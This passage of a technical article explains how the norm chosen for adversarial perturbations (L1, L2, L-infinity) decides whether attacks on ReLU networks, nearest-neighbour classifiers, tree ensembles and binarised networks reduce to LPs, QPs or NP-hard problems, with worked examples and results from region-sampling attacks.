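Suppose the linear region ends at δ₁ = 0.22. This adds the constraint δ₁ ≤ 0.22 to the program. The L-infinity solution (0.2, 0.2) satisfies it and remains optimal. The L1 solution (0.3, 0) and the L2 solution (0.24, 0.12) both violate it.

To find the new solutions, follow the line 2δ₁ + δ₂ = 0.6, on which δ₂ = 0.6 − 2δ₁. For δ₁ between 0 and 0.3, the quantities to minimise are:

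- L-infinity: the larger of δ₁ and 0.6 − 2δ₁, which falls until δ₁ = 0.2 and then rises.
- L1: 0.6 − δ₁, which falls all the way to δ₁ = 0.3.
- L2: 5δ₁² − 2.4δ₁ + 0.36, the squared length, which falls until δ₁ = 0.24 and then rises.

The L1 and L2 quantities are both still falling at 0.22, so both solutions stop at the boundary, at (0.22, 0.16). The L1 norm of this point is 0.38, up 27% from 0.3. Its L2 norm is √0.074 ≈ 0.272, up only 1.4% from 0.268. Other limits affect the norms in other combinations:

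| Extra constraint | L-infinity | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0.2, 0.2), norm 0.2 | (0.3, 0), norm 0.3 | (0.24, 0.12), norm 0.268 |
| δ₁ ≤ 0.25 | unchanged | (0.25, 0.1), norm 0.35 | unchanged |
| δ₁ ≤ 0.22 | unchanged | (0.22, 0.16), norm 0.38 | (0.22, 0.16), norm 0.272 |
| δ₁ ≤ 0.15 | (0.15, 0.3), norm 0.3 | (0.15, 0.3), norm 0.45 | (0.15, 0.3), norm 0.335 |
| δ₂ ≤ 0.15 | (0.225, 0.15), norm 0.225 | unchanged | unchanged |

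A limit on δ₁ affects the L1 solution most, because that solution changes only the input with the larger weight. A limit on δ₂ affects only the L-infinity solution. When the constraints leave little freedom, as with δ₁ ≤ 0.15, all three norms give the same solution.

A binding region boundary also makes the result less certain, since the network follows a different affine formula on the other side. The test by Croce and colleagues compares the distance to the region's boundary with the distance to the decision boundary, and its outcome here depends on the norm. Suppose δ₁ = 0.22 is the only region boundary nearby. Its weight vector is (1, 0), whose dual norm is 1 in every case, so it lies 0.22 away in all three norms. Under L-infinity the decision boundary is closer, at 0.2, so the program's answer is the true minimum for the whole network. Under L1 and L2 the region boundary is closer. The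 true minimum could then be anywhere from 0.22, the least it takes to leave the region, to the best solution inside it, which is 0.38 under L1 and 0.272 under L2.

A solver that adds constraints lazily, as Bastani and colleagues' does, would finish this example after one solve under L-infinity. Under L1 or L2, the first solution would violate the limit, and the solver would have to run again. An analyst therefore can't keep only the region constraints that mattered under one norm when solving under another.

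### Why L1 solutions are sparse, L-infinity solutions saturated and L2 solutions spread out

The closest point on a hyperplane is the point where a ball growing from the origin first touches it. Franceschi and colleagues use this picture to derive the distances. The L-infinity ball is a box, and its first contact with a hyperplane always includes a corner. Every coordinate of a corner is +ε or −ε, so this solution is saturated. The L1 ball is a diamond and also makes contact at a corner, but its corners each have only one nonzero coordinate, so the solution is sparse. For a 784-pixel image, the diamond has 1,568 corners and the box has 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶. The L2 ball has no corners and touches the hyperplane at a point along the weight vector w, so every pixel with a nonzero weight changes.

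Under L1, changing any pixel by a further 0.01 adds 0.01 to the norm, so the most efficient plan is to change the pixel with the most effect on the scores. Under L-infinity, once one pixel has changed by ε, the others can change just as much without increasing the norm. Under L2, each further change to a pixel adds more to the norm the more that pixel has already changed. It is therefore best to share the change among the pixels until the ratio of the effect on the scores to the increase in the norm is the same for every pixel, which happens when the changes are proportional to the weights.

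Pixel limits modify these patterns without making the problem much harder. Croce and colleagues note that for a linear classifier they still leave a simple convex problem. Let rᵢ be the room that pixel i has to move in the direction of its weight's sign before it reaches 0 or 1. Then the solutions are:

- L1: change the pixel with the largest weight by its full rᵢ, then the pixel with the next largest, and so on until w·δ = b.
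- L-infinity: |δᵢ| is ε or rᵢ, whichever is smaller.
- L2: |δᵢ| is λ|wᵢ| or rᵢ, whichever is smaller.

The numbers ε and λ are just large enough for w·δ to reach b. For example, suppose b = 10, the three largest weights are 5, 4 and 3, and each of those pixels can move by at most 1. The hyperplane formula gives an L1 distance of 10/5 = 2, but no pixel can move by 2. The actual solution changes the first two pixels by 1 and the third by 1/3, for a norm of about 2.33. Under L-infinity the changes are usually much smaller, so a limit matters mainly for pixels that are already close to 0 or 1. For instance, a black background pixel in an MNIST image cannot become darker, so an L-infinity attack does not change it if its weight is negative.

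Region boundaries can point in any direction, so no recipe that simple works for them. We can still bound the number of changed pixels by counting the constraints that bind at a corner. We write each change as δᵢ = uᵢ − vᵢ, where uᵢ ≥ 0 is the amount by which the pixel rises and vᵢ ≥ 0 the amount by which it falls, and minimise the sum of all the uᵢ and vᵢ. This is the L1 program again, now with 2d variables. The University of Waterloo's *geometry of lp* proves that a corner is the same thing as a basic feasible solution, which in a problem with 2d variables is an allowed point where 2d linearly independent constraints bind. If only m of the region, class and pixel constraints bind, the rest must come from the conditions uᵢ ≥ 0 and vᵢ ≥ 0. At least 2d − m of the variables are then zero, so at most m entries of δ can be nonzero.

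The example matches this count. Without the region limit, only the class inequality binds, and the L1 solution (0.3, 0) has one nonzero entry. With the region limit δ₁ ≤ 0.22, two constraints bind, and the solution (0.22, 0.16) has two nonzero entries.

For L-infinity, the variables are the d entries of δ and ε itself, so a corner needs d + 1 binding constraints. If m of these are region, class or pixel constraints, at least d + 1 − m entries of δ must equal +ε or −ε. When m = 1, every entry does, as in (0.2, 0.2). Adding the constraint δ₂ ≤ 0.15 makes m = 2, so only one entry has to equal +ε or −ε, as in (0.225, 0.15).

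The L2 solution is a weighted sum of the weight vectors of the m binding constraints. It need not be at a corner, and there is no general limit on how many of its entries are nonzero. In the example, (0.22, 0.16) = 0.16 · (2, 1) − 0.1 · (1, 0), where (2, 1) comes from the class inequality and (1, 0) from the region limit. In a real network, a region boundary usually has nonzero weights on many pixels, so the sum is usually nonzero at many pixels too.

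An L1 solution can have far fewer than m nonzero entries. UCLA's slides describe a test with an unknown vector of 1,000 entries, ten of them nonzero, and 100 random linear equations that the vector satisfies. The bound allows up to 100 nonzero entries, but minimising the L1 norm recovered the original vector exactly. Boyd and colleagues write that minimising L1 "tends to yield sparse" solutions for problems of this kind. The test was favourable to L1 because a very sparse solution existed and the equations were random, and neither is guaranteed in a network's linear region.

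In networks, m may be large. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* says that many of a region's constraints bind at the solution of the L2 program. If the same is true under L1, the best perturbation within one region may have to change many pixels, even when another region contains a smaller perturbation that changes fewer. Searching only one region can then overstate both the distance to an adversarial example and the number of pixels an attacker must change.

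Searches that are not confined to one region show the same contrast between the norms. Franceschi and colleagues attacked VGG-19, a large image classifier, in several p-norms. The perturbations concentrated on a few pixels as p approached 1 and spread over all of them as p grew. But their attack, DeepFool, repeatedly replaces the classifier with a linear approximation and moves towards the resulting hyperplanes, so the pattern partly comes from the hyperplane formula.

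*Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) uses an exact search, run with a mixed-integer solver, to find the closest adversarial examples for an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 50 units. In its illustration, which turns a 9 into a 4, only the L1 perturbation is sparse; the L-infinity perturbation is not. According to the paper, an L1 norm of 5 spread evenly over an MNIST image would change each pixel by only about 0.006.

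## Which attack problems become quadratic programs, and which do not?

Within one linear region, finding the smallest L2 perturbation is a quadratic program because all the constraints are linear and the norm is in the objective, where we can square it without changing which perturbation is smallest. Problems that lack either property can be easier or much harder than a quadratic program. In some of them, the L1 and L-infinity versions are quadratic programs and the L2 version is not.

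### When the norm is a budget

The fixed-budget form moves the norm from the objective to the constraints. For one linear region and one target class, let b again be the lead of the original class and w the vector of weights. The most harmful perturbation solves:

maximise w·δ
subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,
x + δ in the linear region,
and x + δ ∈ [0,1]^d.

The decision changes if the maximum reaches b. The L-infinity and L1 budgets use the same norm inequalities as the minimum-norm programs, except that ε is now fixed and L1 also needs t₁ + … + t_d ≤ ε. Both problems are LPs. The L2 budget is the quadratic constraint δ₁² + … + δ_d² ≤ ε². Because the objective is linear and this constraint bounds an L2 norm, the problem is an SOCP. A solver that handles only QPs can't solve it, because QPs require linear constraints.

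If neither the region nor the pixel limits bind, the maximum of w·δ is ε times the dual norm of w. With w = (2, 1) and ε = 0.25, the maximum is 0.75 under L-infinity, about 0.56 under L2 and 0.5 under L1. If b = 0.6, only the L-infinity attacker succeeds, because only its maximum exceeds b.

An analyst who only needs to know whether a budget ε is large enough can avoid the SOCP by solving the minimum-norm QP and comparing the length of its solution with ε. This doesn't find the most harmful perturbation within the budget, which is generally a different point. An SOCP solver can also handle the minimum-norm form by minimising t subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ t.

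The rule is also limited to these three norms. According to *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, the search within one region works for any p-norm as long as a fast solver exists for the resulting convex problem. For p = 1.5 or p = 8, that problem is neither an LP nor a QP.

### Quadratic objectives

Some attacks have a quadratic objective whatever the norm. For example, if a ReLU network predicts several numbers rather than a class, its error within one linear region is r + Vδ, where r is the error at the original input and V is a matrix. The squared error ‖r + Vδ‖₂² is therefore a convex quadratic function of δ.

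An attacker who wants the outputs to approach chosen values minimises the squared distance between the outputs and those values. With an L1 or L-infinity budget, this is a convex quadratic program (QP). An L2 budget adds a quadratic constraint, so the problem is no longer a QP, but a solver can rewrite it as a second-order cone program (SOCP).

An attacker who wants the largest possible error maximises the same convex function, which is a nonconvex problem. If the network has a single output, the error is r + v·δ, and its square is largest where v·δ is either largest or smallest. It is therefore enough to maximise and minimise v·δ, which is linear in δ. When the ball is the only constraint, the largest squared error is (|r| + ε‖v‖)², where ‖v‖ is the dual norm. With several outputs, this method no longer works, and the difficulty depends on the shape of the ball.

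All these objectives have the form

q(δ) = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

apart from a constant. Here g is the gradient at the original input and H is the matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian. The function is convex if H has no negative eigenvalue. The same form appears when someone approximates a smooth network by its second-order Taylor expansion, and H can then have eigenvalues of both signs. As an example, take q(δ) = δ₁ + δ₂², which is convex, and a budget of 1, with no pixel limits or region boundaries.

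A convex quadratic q reaches its maximum over the L1 ball of radius ε at one of the ball's 2d corners, the points ±εeᵢ, where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. To see why, note that any δ in the ball is a weighted average of corners. We give the corner sign(δᵢ)εeᵢ the weight |δᵢ|/ε. These weights add up to ‖δ‖₁/ε, which is at most 1, and we split any remaining weight equally between εe₁ and −εe₁, which cancel. Because q is convex, its value at a weighted average is at most the weighted average of its values, so q(δ) can't exceed the largest value at a corner.

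At the corner ±εeᵢ, q equals ±εgᵢ + ½ε²Hᵢᵢ. The maximum is therefore the largest of the d numbers ε|gᵢ| + ½ε²Hᵢᵢ, and the off-diagonal entries of H don't affect it. In the example both numbers are 1, so the maximum is 1. If some corners lie outside the pixel limits, the calculation gives an upper bound.

The proof needs convexity. For example, the nonconvex function δ₁δ₂ is zero at all four corners of the two-dimensional unit L1 ball but 0.25 at (0.5, 0.5). The L1 problem is NP-hard in general for nonconvex quadratics, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves it unless P = NP. This follows from the Motzkin–Straus theorem, which links the problem to finding the largest group of mutually connected nodes in a graph. If k is the size of that group and A is the matrix with a 1 for each connected pair of nodes and zeros elsewhere, the maximum of δᵀAδ over the unit L1 ball is 1 − 1/k.

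**L-infinity.** A convex quadratic also has its maximum over a box at a corner, but a box in d dimensions has 2^d corners. The problem is NP-hard even for convex quadratics, because it includes the problem of splitting a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. That problem is equivalent to maximising the sum of (δᵢ − δⱼ)² over all edges, with every δᵢ between −1 and 1. At a corner, each edge contributes 4 if its ends have opposite signs and 0 otherwise, so the maximum is four times the largest possible number of edges between the groups. In the small example, the maximum is 2, at (1, 1) and (1, −1).

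**L2.** Maximising a quadratic over an L2 ball is called the trust-region problem, and it is tractable even when the quadratic is not convex. Suppose that a point δ* of length ε and a number λ ≥ 0 satisfy (λI − H)δ* = g, and that λI − H has no negative eigenvalue. Then δ* is a global maximum. To prove this, consider the function

q(δ) + ½λ(ε² − ‖δ‖₂²).

This function is concave and its gradient is zero at δ*, so δ* maximises it. It is at least as large as q everywhere in the ball and equals q at δ*, so q(δ) ≤ q(δ*) for every δ in the ball. A suitable λ always exists, with λ = 0 if the maximum is inside the ball, so solving the problem is mainly a search for this one number. In the example, λ = 2 and the maximum of 1.25 occurs at (0.5, ±0.866).

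This result holds only when the ball is the only constraint. With pixel limits added, a large enough ε makes the allowed set the whole box, and the problem is NP-hard again.

### A current example: Taylor bounds for smooth networks

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, use quadratic models to bound the output of networks with smooth activations, such as tanh. If f is the lead of class l over class c, an upper bound below zero proves that no perturbation within the budget changes the decision to l. Their bound comes from the inequality

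f(x + δ) ≤ f(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + (M/6)‖δ‖₂³,

where M limits how fast the Hessian can change. Their main technical contribution is a way to compute such an M layer by layer.

They maximise each term on the right-hand side separately and add the results, rather than maximising the whole expression exactly. This gives a formula for each ball. Let λ₊ be the largest eigenvalue of H, or zero if that eigenvalue is negative.

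- L2: f(x) + ε‖g‖₂ + ½ε²λ₊ + Mε³/6.
- L-infinity: f(x) + ε‖g‖₁ + ½dε²λ₊ + M(ε√d)³/6.

The factor d in the second formula comes from replacing the box in the quadratic term with the smallest L2 ball that contains it. That ball has radius ε√d. This replacement makes the NP-hard maximisation tractable but can loosen the bound considerably. For q(δ) = δ₁ + δ₂² with a budget of 1, the formulas give 2 under L2 and 3 under L-infinity, while the true maxima are 1.25 and 2.

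The exact maximisation over the L2 ball is more tractable than Entesari and Fazlyab suggest. They describe it as generally intractable because it combines a nonconvex quadratic with a cubic term. But the cubic term depends only on the length of δ, so it is constant on any sphere around the origin. The problem on each sphere is then a version of the trust-region problem, which leaves only a search over the radius. They mention numerical methods that would give tighter bounds, but say that the gains in their experiments were modest for the extra computation.

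When the bound is too loose, they split the input box into smaller boxes and bound each one. Halving a box's sides halves the linear term but divides the quadratic term by about four and the cubic term by eight, so second-order information helps most on small boxes. In their test, a tanh network with six inputs controlled a simulated quadrotor. At a tolerance of 0.01, the second-order method needed about 120,000 boxes and 109 seconds, compared with 908,000 boxes and 320 seconds for a first-order method. At 0.001, it needed 435,000 boxes compared with 1.6 million, but the times were nearly equal, at 531 and 555 seconds. Every run used boxes as inputs, so the experiment doesn't test the L2 formula.

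### Nearest-neighbour classifiers

Networks are not the only classifiers with polytopes on which the decision is easy to describe. A 1-nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the label of the closest training point. If it measures closeness by Euclidean distance, an input z is at least as close to training point p as to training point s when

‖z − p‖₂² ≤ ‖z − s‖₂².

The term ‖z‖₂² appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves the linear inequality 2(s − p)·z ≤ ‖s‖₂² − ‖p‖₂². The inputs closest to p therefore form a polytope, and the classifier gives them all the same label. In *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019) find the closest adversarial example by solving one convex program for each polytope whose label differs from the original input's and keeping the nearest solution. Each program is an LP under L1 and L-infinity and a QP under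 L2, as in a linear region of a ReLU network. It needs no inequality to enforce the new label, because every input in the polytope has that label.

For example, suppose the only training points are (0, 0) in class A and (2, 1) in class B. The boundary is 2z₁ + z₂ = 2.5. Its distance from the origin is about 0.83 under L-infinity, 1.12 under L2 and 1.25 under L1. The L2 distance is half the distance between the training points.

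The classifier's distance matters as well as the attacker's. If the classifier compared these points by L1 distance, the boundary would be vertical at z₁ = 1.5 below z₂ = 0, slant back to z₁ = 0.5 at z₂ = 1, and be vertical again above that. Neither side of this boundary is convex, so a single LP or QP could not search either side, even if the attacker measured perturbations in L2.

With n training points, a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier has n polytopes with up to n − 1 inequalities each. A classifier that takes a vote among the k nearest points can have a separate polytope for each set of k points. For n = 1,000 and k = 3, there can be up to 166,167,000 polytopes, each with up to 2,991 inequalities. Yang and colleagues found that the running time depends mainly on the number of polytopes, rather than on the program for each one. For larger k, they search only the polytopes that contain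 the nearest training points with a different label, so the result is an upper bound on the true distance.

### Decision trees

Each internal node of a decision tree compares one feature of the input with a threshold, and each leaf gives a prediction. The inputs that reach a given leaf form a box with sides parallel to the axes. To find the point in a box closest to the original input, we move each feature that is outside its interval to the nearest end of that interval and leave the others unchanged. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On ℓ_p-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, note that this point is the closest in every p-norm. Attacking a single tree therefore requires only a distance calculation for each leaf, not an LP or a QP.

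Which leaf is closest can still depend on the norm. If reaching one leaf requires changing the input by (0.3, 0) and reaching another requires (0.2, 0.2), the first is closer under L1 (0.3 against 0.4), but the second is closer under L2 (0.283 against 0.3) and L-infinity (0.2 against 0.3).

Most practical tree-based classifiers add up the predictions of many trees. Each combination of leaves, one from each tree, can correspond to a different box of inputs, so 20 trees with eight leaves each allow up to 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, combinations. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) search these combinations with a mixed-integer solver. Their program has a 0/1 variable for each threshold comparison and further variables that pick one leaf per tree. Linear constraints keep the comparisons and leaves consistent and require the sum of the predictions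 to change sign.

In this program, even the squared L2 norm is linear. The comparisons determine which interval each feature is in, and the distance from the original value to the closest point of each interval is known. The squared distances are therefore constants, computed in advance, and the 0/1 variables select among them.

Their toy example starts from the input (0, 3). The variables p₀ and p₁ equal 1 if the first feature is below 2 and below 1, respectively, and p₂ equals 1 if the second feature is below 1. The objectives are:

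- squared L2: 4 − 3p₀ − p₁ + 4p₂;
- L1: 2 − p₀ − p₁ + 2p₂.

For instance, a first feature between 1 and 2 gives p₀ = 1 and p₁ = 0, so with p₂ = 0 both objectives equal 1. A first feature of 2 or more gives p₀ = p₁ = 0, so the objectives are 4 and 2. Switching from L1 to L2 changes only the coefficients. L-infinity needs one extra variable, which must be at least as large as the distance each feature moves. The problem is an MILP under all three norms.

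Attacking a tree ensemble can be hard even when the objective is linear. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that finding any input with a positive total prediction, at whatever distance, is NP-complete. They start from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies a list of clauses. Each clause becomes a tree that returns 1 if the clause holds and minus the total number of clauses if it fails, so the sum is positive only when every clause holds. The proof does not involve a norm, so no choice of norm avoids the difficulty. For one ensemble of 1,000 trees, which they had trained to resist attacks, the solver had not finished after a day.

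### Decision stumps

A decision stump is a tree with a single comparison. A sum of stumps can be written as a sum of step functions, one for each feature. For these ensembles, the norm does change the complexity of the attack problem.

Suppose the classifier's score is positive and the attacker wants to push it below zero. Three features can each cross one threshold:

| Feature | Change needed | Fall in the score |
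|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 6 |

With an L-infinity budget of 0.5, all three features can cross, and the score falls by 13. Under L2, the squared changes must add up to at most 0.25. Features 1 and 2 can both cross, since 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, and this lowers the score by 7, compared with 6 for feature 3 alone. Under L1, only one feature can cross, and feature 3 is the best choice.

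Under L-infinity, each feature has its own limit, so the attacker can choose the worst value for each one separately. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes an exact check for T stumps that takes time proportional to T log T, mainly to sort the thresholds. Under L1 and L2, one limit covers all the features together, so the attacker has to decide how to divide it among them. This is the knapsack problem of choosing the items with the greatest total value without exceeding a weight limit.

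Wang and colleagues use this resemblance to prove that the exact check is NP-complete for every finite positive p. For a knapsack with weight limit C, they build one stump per item. The stump for an item of weight wᵢ and value vᵢ has its threshold at distance wᵢ^(1/p) from the original input, and crossing that threshold lowers the score by vᵢ. With a budget of ε = C^(1/p), an attack can cross a set of thresholds exactly when the corresponding items fit in the knapsack.

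The published proof has two small errors, but the result is sound. The proof places each feature exactly on its stump's threshold, but the stump changes its output only when the feature goes beyond it. A set of items that just reaches the required value D also brings the score to zero rather than below it. Letting stumps change at the threshold fixes the first error, and replacing D with D − ½ fixes the second when the values are whole numbers. For p = 2 the thresholds contain square roots, but the weights are whole numbers, so accurate enough rounding does not change the answer.

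Knapsack problems are often manageable in practice. Wang and colleagues divide the budget into small steps and work through the features one at a time, computing a lower bound on the score for each amount of budget used. They compared this method with an exact MILP on ensembles of 20 stumps under L1. In separating images of the digits 2 and 6, the exact solver could not certify 9.64% of test images, compared with 9.69% for the approximate method. The approximate method was 40 to 120 times as fast across five datasets, but even the exact solver took about 0.1 seconds or less per input, so NP-completeness was not a practical obstacle at this size.

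*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) extends the hardness result to large-spread ensembles, a restricted class of tree ensembles. Checking them is NP-hard for every whole-number p, including p = 0, which counts the changed features. But for stumps, Wang and colleagues check p = 0 quickly by picking the features that lower the score most. The two results are compatible because the 2024 proof uses deeper trees.

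### Binarised networks and 0/1 inputs

A binarised neural network has weights of −1, 0 or 1, and each hidden unit outputs 0 or 1 depending on the sign of its weighted sum. These networks need little memory and power, which suits small devices. Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, write the fixed-budget search as an integer program with a linear objective. L1 and L-infinity budgets add only linear constraints. For L2 they introduce a variable uⱼ for each input and require:

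uⱼ ≥ xⱼ − x̄ⱼ and uⱼ ≥ x̄ⱼ − xⱼ for every input j,
u₁² + … + u_d² ≤ ε²,

where x̄ is the original input and x the changed one. They found this faster than writing the squared differences directly, although both versions allow the same inputs. They refer to the L2 version as an integer quadratic program, but the quadratic part is in a constraint, so in the terminology used here it is a mixed-integer SOCP.

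In an image with 256 brightness levels, each pixel's squared change can take only finitely many values, so the method for tree ensembles could make this constraint linear as well. It would need up to 255 binary variables per pixel, or about 200,000 for a 28 × 28 image.

The difficulty disappears when every input is either 0 or 1, as in a black-and-white image. Each δᵢ is then −1, 0 or 1, so δᵢ² = |δᵢ|, and

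‖δ‖₂² = ‖δ‖₁ = the number of changed inputs.

When every pixel is 0 or 1, an L2 budget of 2 allows the same perturbations as an L1 budget of 4, namely those that flip at most four pixels. The squared L2 norm is also linear in the changed input z, because it equals the sum of zᵢ over the inputs that were 0 plus the sum of 1 − zᵢ over those that were 1. L-infinity is of no use here because, as Kantchelian and colleagues point out, every change has size 1.

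The linear form is better than the quadratic one for a mixed-integer solver, even though the two agree on all valid inputs. The solver's relaxation allows values between 0 and 1, where the quadratic form is smaller. A pixel that moves halfway from 0 to 1 adds 0.5 to the linear form but only 0.25 to the quadratic one. The linear form therefore gives a lower bound on the minimum distance that is at least as high as the quadratic form's.

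### Smooth activations

A network still has linear regions if its ReLUs are replaced with leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by a small factor instead of setting them to zero. A smooth activation such as tanh or the sigmoid removes these regions, so the set of inputs that the network assigns to the target class has a curved boundary and is generally not convex. For example, suppose class B wins when tanh(z₁) + tanh(z₂) ≤ 0.5. The points (0.54, 0) and (0, 0.54) both belong to class B, but their midpoint (0.27, 0.27) does not, because the sum there is about 0.53.

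This set is the same in every norm, so choosing L1 or L-infinity does not restore a linear program. But a smooth function applied only at the output does not necessarily curve the decision boundary. Logistic regression applies a sigmoid to one weighted sum, and since the sigmoid preserves order, the boundary is still a hyperplane.

Mixed-integer programming doesn't solve the problem exactly either. A 0/1 variable can indicate which of a ReLU's two linear pieces applies, but no finite number of linear pieces reproduces tanh. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore split the input set and compute bounds, which can prove that an input is safe. An attacker can instead use a general nonlinear solver, which searches for a good solution near its starting point.

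Liang, Liang and colleagues (2022) observe in *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓ_p Metrics* that the widely used solvers Ipopt and Knitro require differentiable functions, whereas the L1 and L-infinity norms have kinks. They use PyGRANSO, which allows kinks and applies sequential quadratic programming. At each step, this method builds a quadratic model of the problem with linear approximations of the constraints, and solves a QP to choose a direction. QPs therefore appear under every norm, but as steps towards a solution rather than as exact statements of the attack.

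The L-infinity norm causes a further problem because its derivative involves only the pixels with the largest change, so the solver updates few pixels at a time. Liang and colleagues first replace the norm with a separate limit on each pixel, as in the linear program. A large image then has hundreds of thousands of constraints, which slow a general solver, so they combine the constraint violations into one number that must be zero. In a test on CIFAR-10, only the version with both changes finished within ten minutes.

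The resulting attack matched a leading gradient attack on an L2-trained CIFAR-10 network, with robust accuracies of 81.0% and 81.1%. On an L-infinity-trained network it was weaker, leaving 72.8% of images correctly classified, while the gradient attack left 68.0%. All four figures are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy.

### The problem classes by norm

In the table, "smallest" means the minimum-norm form and "budget" means the fixed-budget form. In the rows on maximising a quadratic, the ball is the only constraint.

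| Problem | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ReLU region, smallest | LP | convex QP | LP | The constraints are linear, and squaring the L2 norm preserves its minimiser |
| One ReLU region, budget | LP | SOCP | LP | The L2 ball is a curved constraint |
| Minimise squared error in one region, budget | convex QP | SOCP after rewriting | convex QP | The objective is quadratic in every norm |
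| Maximise a convex quadratic | check 2d corners | trust-region problem | NP-hard | The diamond has 2d corners, the sphere none and the box 2^d |
| Maximise a nonconvex quadratic | NP-hard | trust-region problem | NP-hard | The maximum need not be at a corner, but the L2 conditions still apply |
| One cell of a Euclidean 1-nearest-neighbour classifier, smallest | LP | convex QP | LP | The squared terms cancel, so the cell is a polytope |
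| Single decision tree, smallest | distance to each leaf | distance to each leaf | distance to each leaf | Leaves are boxes, whose closest point is the same in every norm |
| Tree ensemble, smallest | MILP | MILP | MILP | The 0/1 variables select distances computed in advance |
| Stump ensemble, budget | NP-complete | NP-complete | polynomial time | Features share the L1 and L2 budgets but have separate L-infinity limits |
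| Binarised network, budget | MILP | mixed-integer SOCP | MILP | The L2 budget is a quadratic constraint |
| Binarised network with 0/1 inputs, budget | MILP | MILP | no useful limit | Squared L2 equals L1, and every change has L-infinity size 1 |
| Smooth network, either form | nonconvex | nonconvex | nonconvex | The network's curved constraints or objective remain in every norm |

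## How does an attack search many regions by solving quadratic programs?

Solving the quadratic program in every linear region and keeping the shortest perturbation would give the closest adversarial example, but a network has far too many regions for that. In 2018, Croce and Hein proposed solving the program only in randomly chosen regions near the best adversarial example found so far. A 2019 version with a much faster solver showed that one network had almost no robustness under L2, although it had seemed fairly robust when tested with other attacks.

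### Why one region is too few and all regions are too many

In the one-input network with scores f_A = 0.9 and f_B = max(0, x) + 10 max(0, 0.45 − x), the program for the region containing x = 0.5 returns 0.9. But the decision also changes at 0.4, which is much closer to x = 0.5.

Leaving out the region's boundaries doesn't solve this problem, because the solution may lie outside the region, where the affine formula may not hold. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports a test of a linear program with pixel limits and one class constraint but no region constraints. For all 54 pairs of source and target classes, across three architectures, the solution lay outside the region that supplied the formula. In the one case illustrated, the network still assigned the solution to the original class.

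Seck, Loosli and Canu (2021) point out in *Linear Program Powered Attack* that 20 hidden units in one layer can divide a two-dimensional input space into at most 211 regions. An attack that checks every region would therefore need to consider at most 211 of the more than one million activation patterns. This helps little with images, because every pattern of a layer can occur if the layer has no more units than the image has pixels.

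Croce and Hein rejected the more natural plan of solving the program in one region, then crossing into the next to follow the decision boundary. The solution usually lies where several of the region's boundaries meet, so there is no single next region. Up to 2^k regions meet where k boundaries cross, which is about a billion for k = 30. Even if an attack could check them all, it might find only longer perturbations and get stuck.

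### Sampling regions at random

The 2018 attack starts from an adversarial example that another attack has found. Croce and Hein used DeepFool, which is fast but not very accurate, and then bisected the line segment between its result and the original input to reach the decision boundary. They also solved the program in the original input's own region and kept the shorter of the two perturbations.

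Let u be the length of the best perturbation so far. The search then proceeds as follows:

1. Make a list of ten perturbations, all copies of the best one.
2. Wide search: choose ten random points around each changed input on the list, at most u away from it. Solve the quadratic program in the region of each point. If a result is shorter than u, it becomes the new best. If it is less than 1.5 times as long as the best and shorter than the longest perturbation on the list, it replaces that one. Do all this five times.
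3. Local search: choose ten random points around the best changed input alone, and treat the results in the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 twice, with the maximum distance reduced to u/2 and then u/3.

This makes 1,531 points per image, including the original input. There may be fewer regions, because several points can share one, and the attack solves each region only once. The list includes slightly worse perturbations so that the search does not settle too early in one neighbourhood.

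The attack samples the direction and distance of each random point uniformly, which does not spread the points evenly through the ball's volume. Points drawn uniformly from the ball would almost all be about u from its center, because in 784 dimensions half the volume lies in the outermost 0.1% of the radius. Large regions are more likely to contain a sampled point, and Croce and Hein consider this an advantage because each program then covers more of the input space.

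The search can still miss the closest example. In the one-input network at x = 0.5, the starting point is 0.9 and u is 0.4. All samples therefore fall between 0.5 and 1.3, within a single region, so the search never reaches the adversarial example at 0.4. With more inputs, the search can move around the original input, but it isn't guaranteed to.

### Comparison with exact minima and with other attacks

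For very small networks, the mixed-integer program of Tjeng and colleagues gives the exact minimum length of an adversarial perturbation. Croce and Hein ran it on the first 50 MNIST test images with two networks, one with a single hidden layer of 50 units and one with hidden layers of 50 and 15 units. The table shows how much longer than this minimum each attack's L2 perturbations were.

| Attack | One hidden layer: average | Worst image | Two hidden layers: average | Worst image |
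|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region search | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 2.7% | 45% | 6.9% | 45% |
| DeepFool | 12.3% | 61% | 14.3% | 60% |
| L-BFGS | 27.5% | 129% | 1.8% | 35% |

The region search found the minimum for all 50 images on both networks. It took about two seconds per image on the first network and less than half a second on the second, while the exact solver needed more than 1,000 seconds. The other attacks had low averages but did badly on a minority of images. Carlini–Wagner on the first network and L-BFGS on the second came close to the minimum for about 70% of images, but found clearly longer perturbations for the rest.

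Exact minima could not feasibly be computed for larger networks, so the main experiment compared the attacks with one another. It covered fully connected networks with one, five and ten hidden layers of 1,024 units, trained on MNIST, German traffic signs and CIFAR-10, both normally and on adversarial examples. On 16 of these 18 networks, Carlini–Wagner's perturbations were on average 1.3% to 9.0% longer than the region search's.

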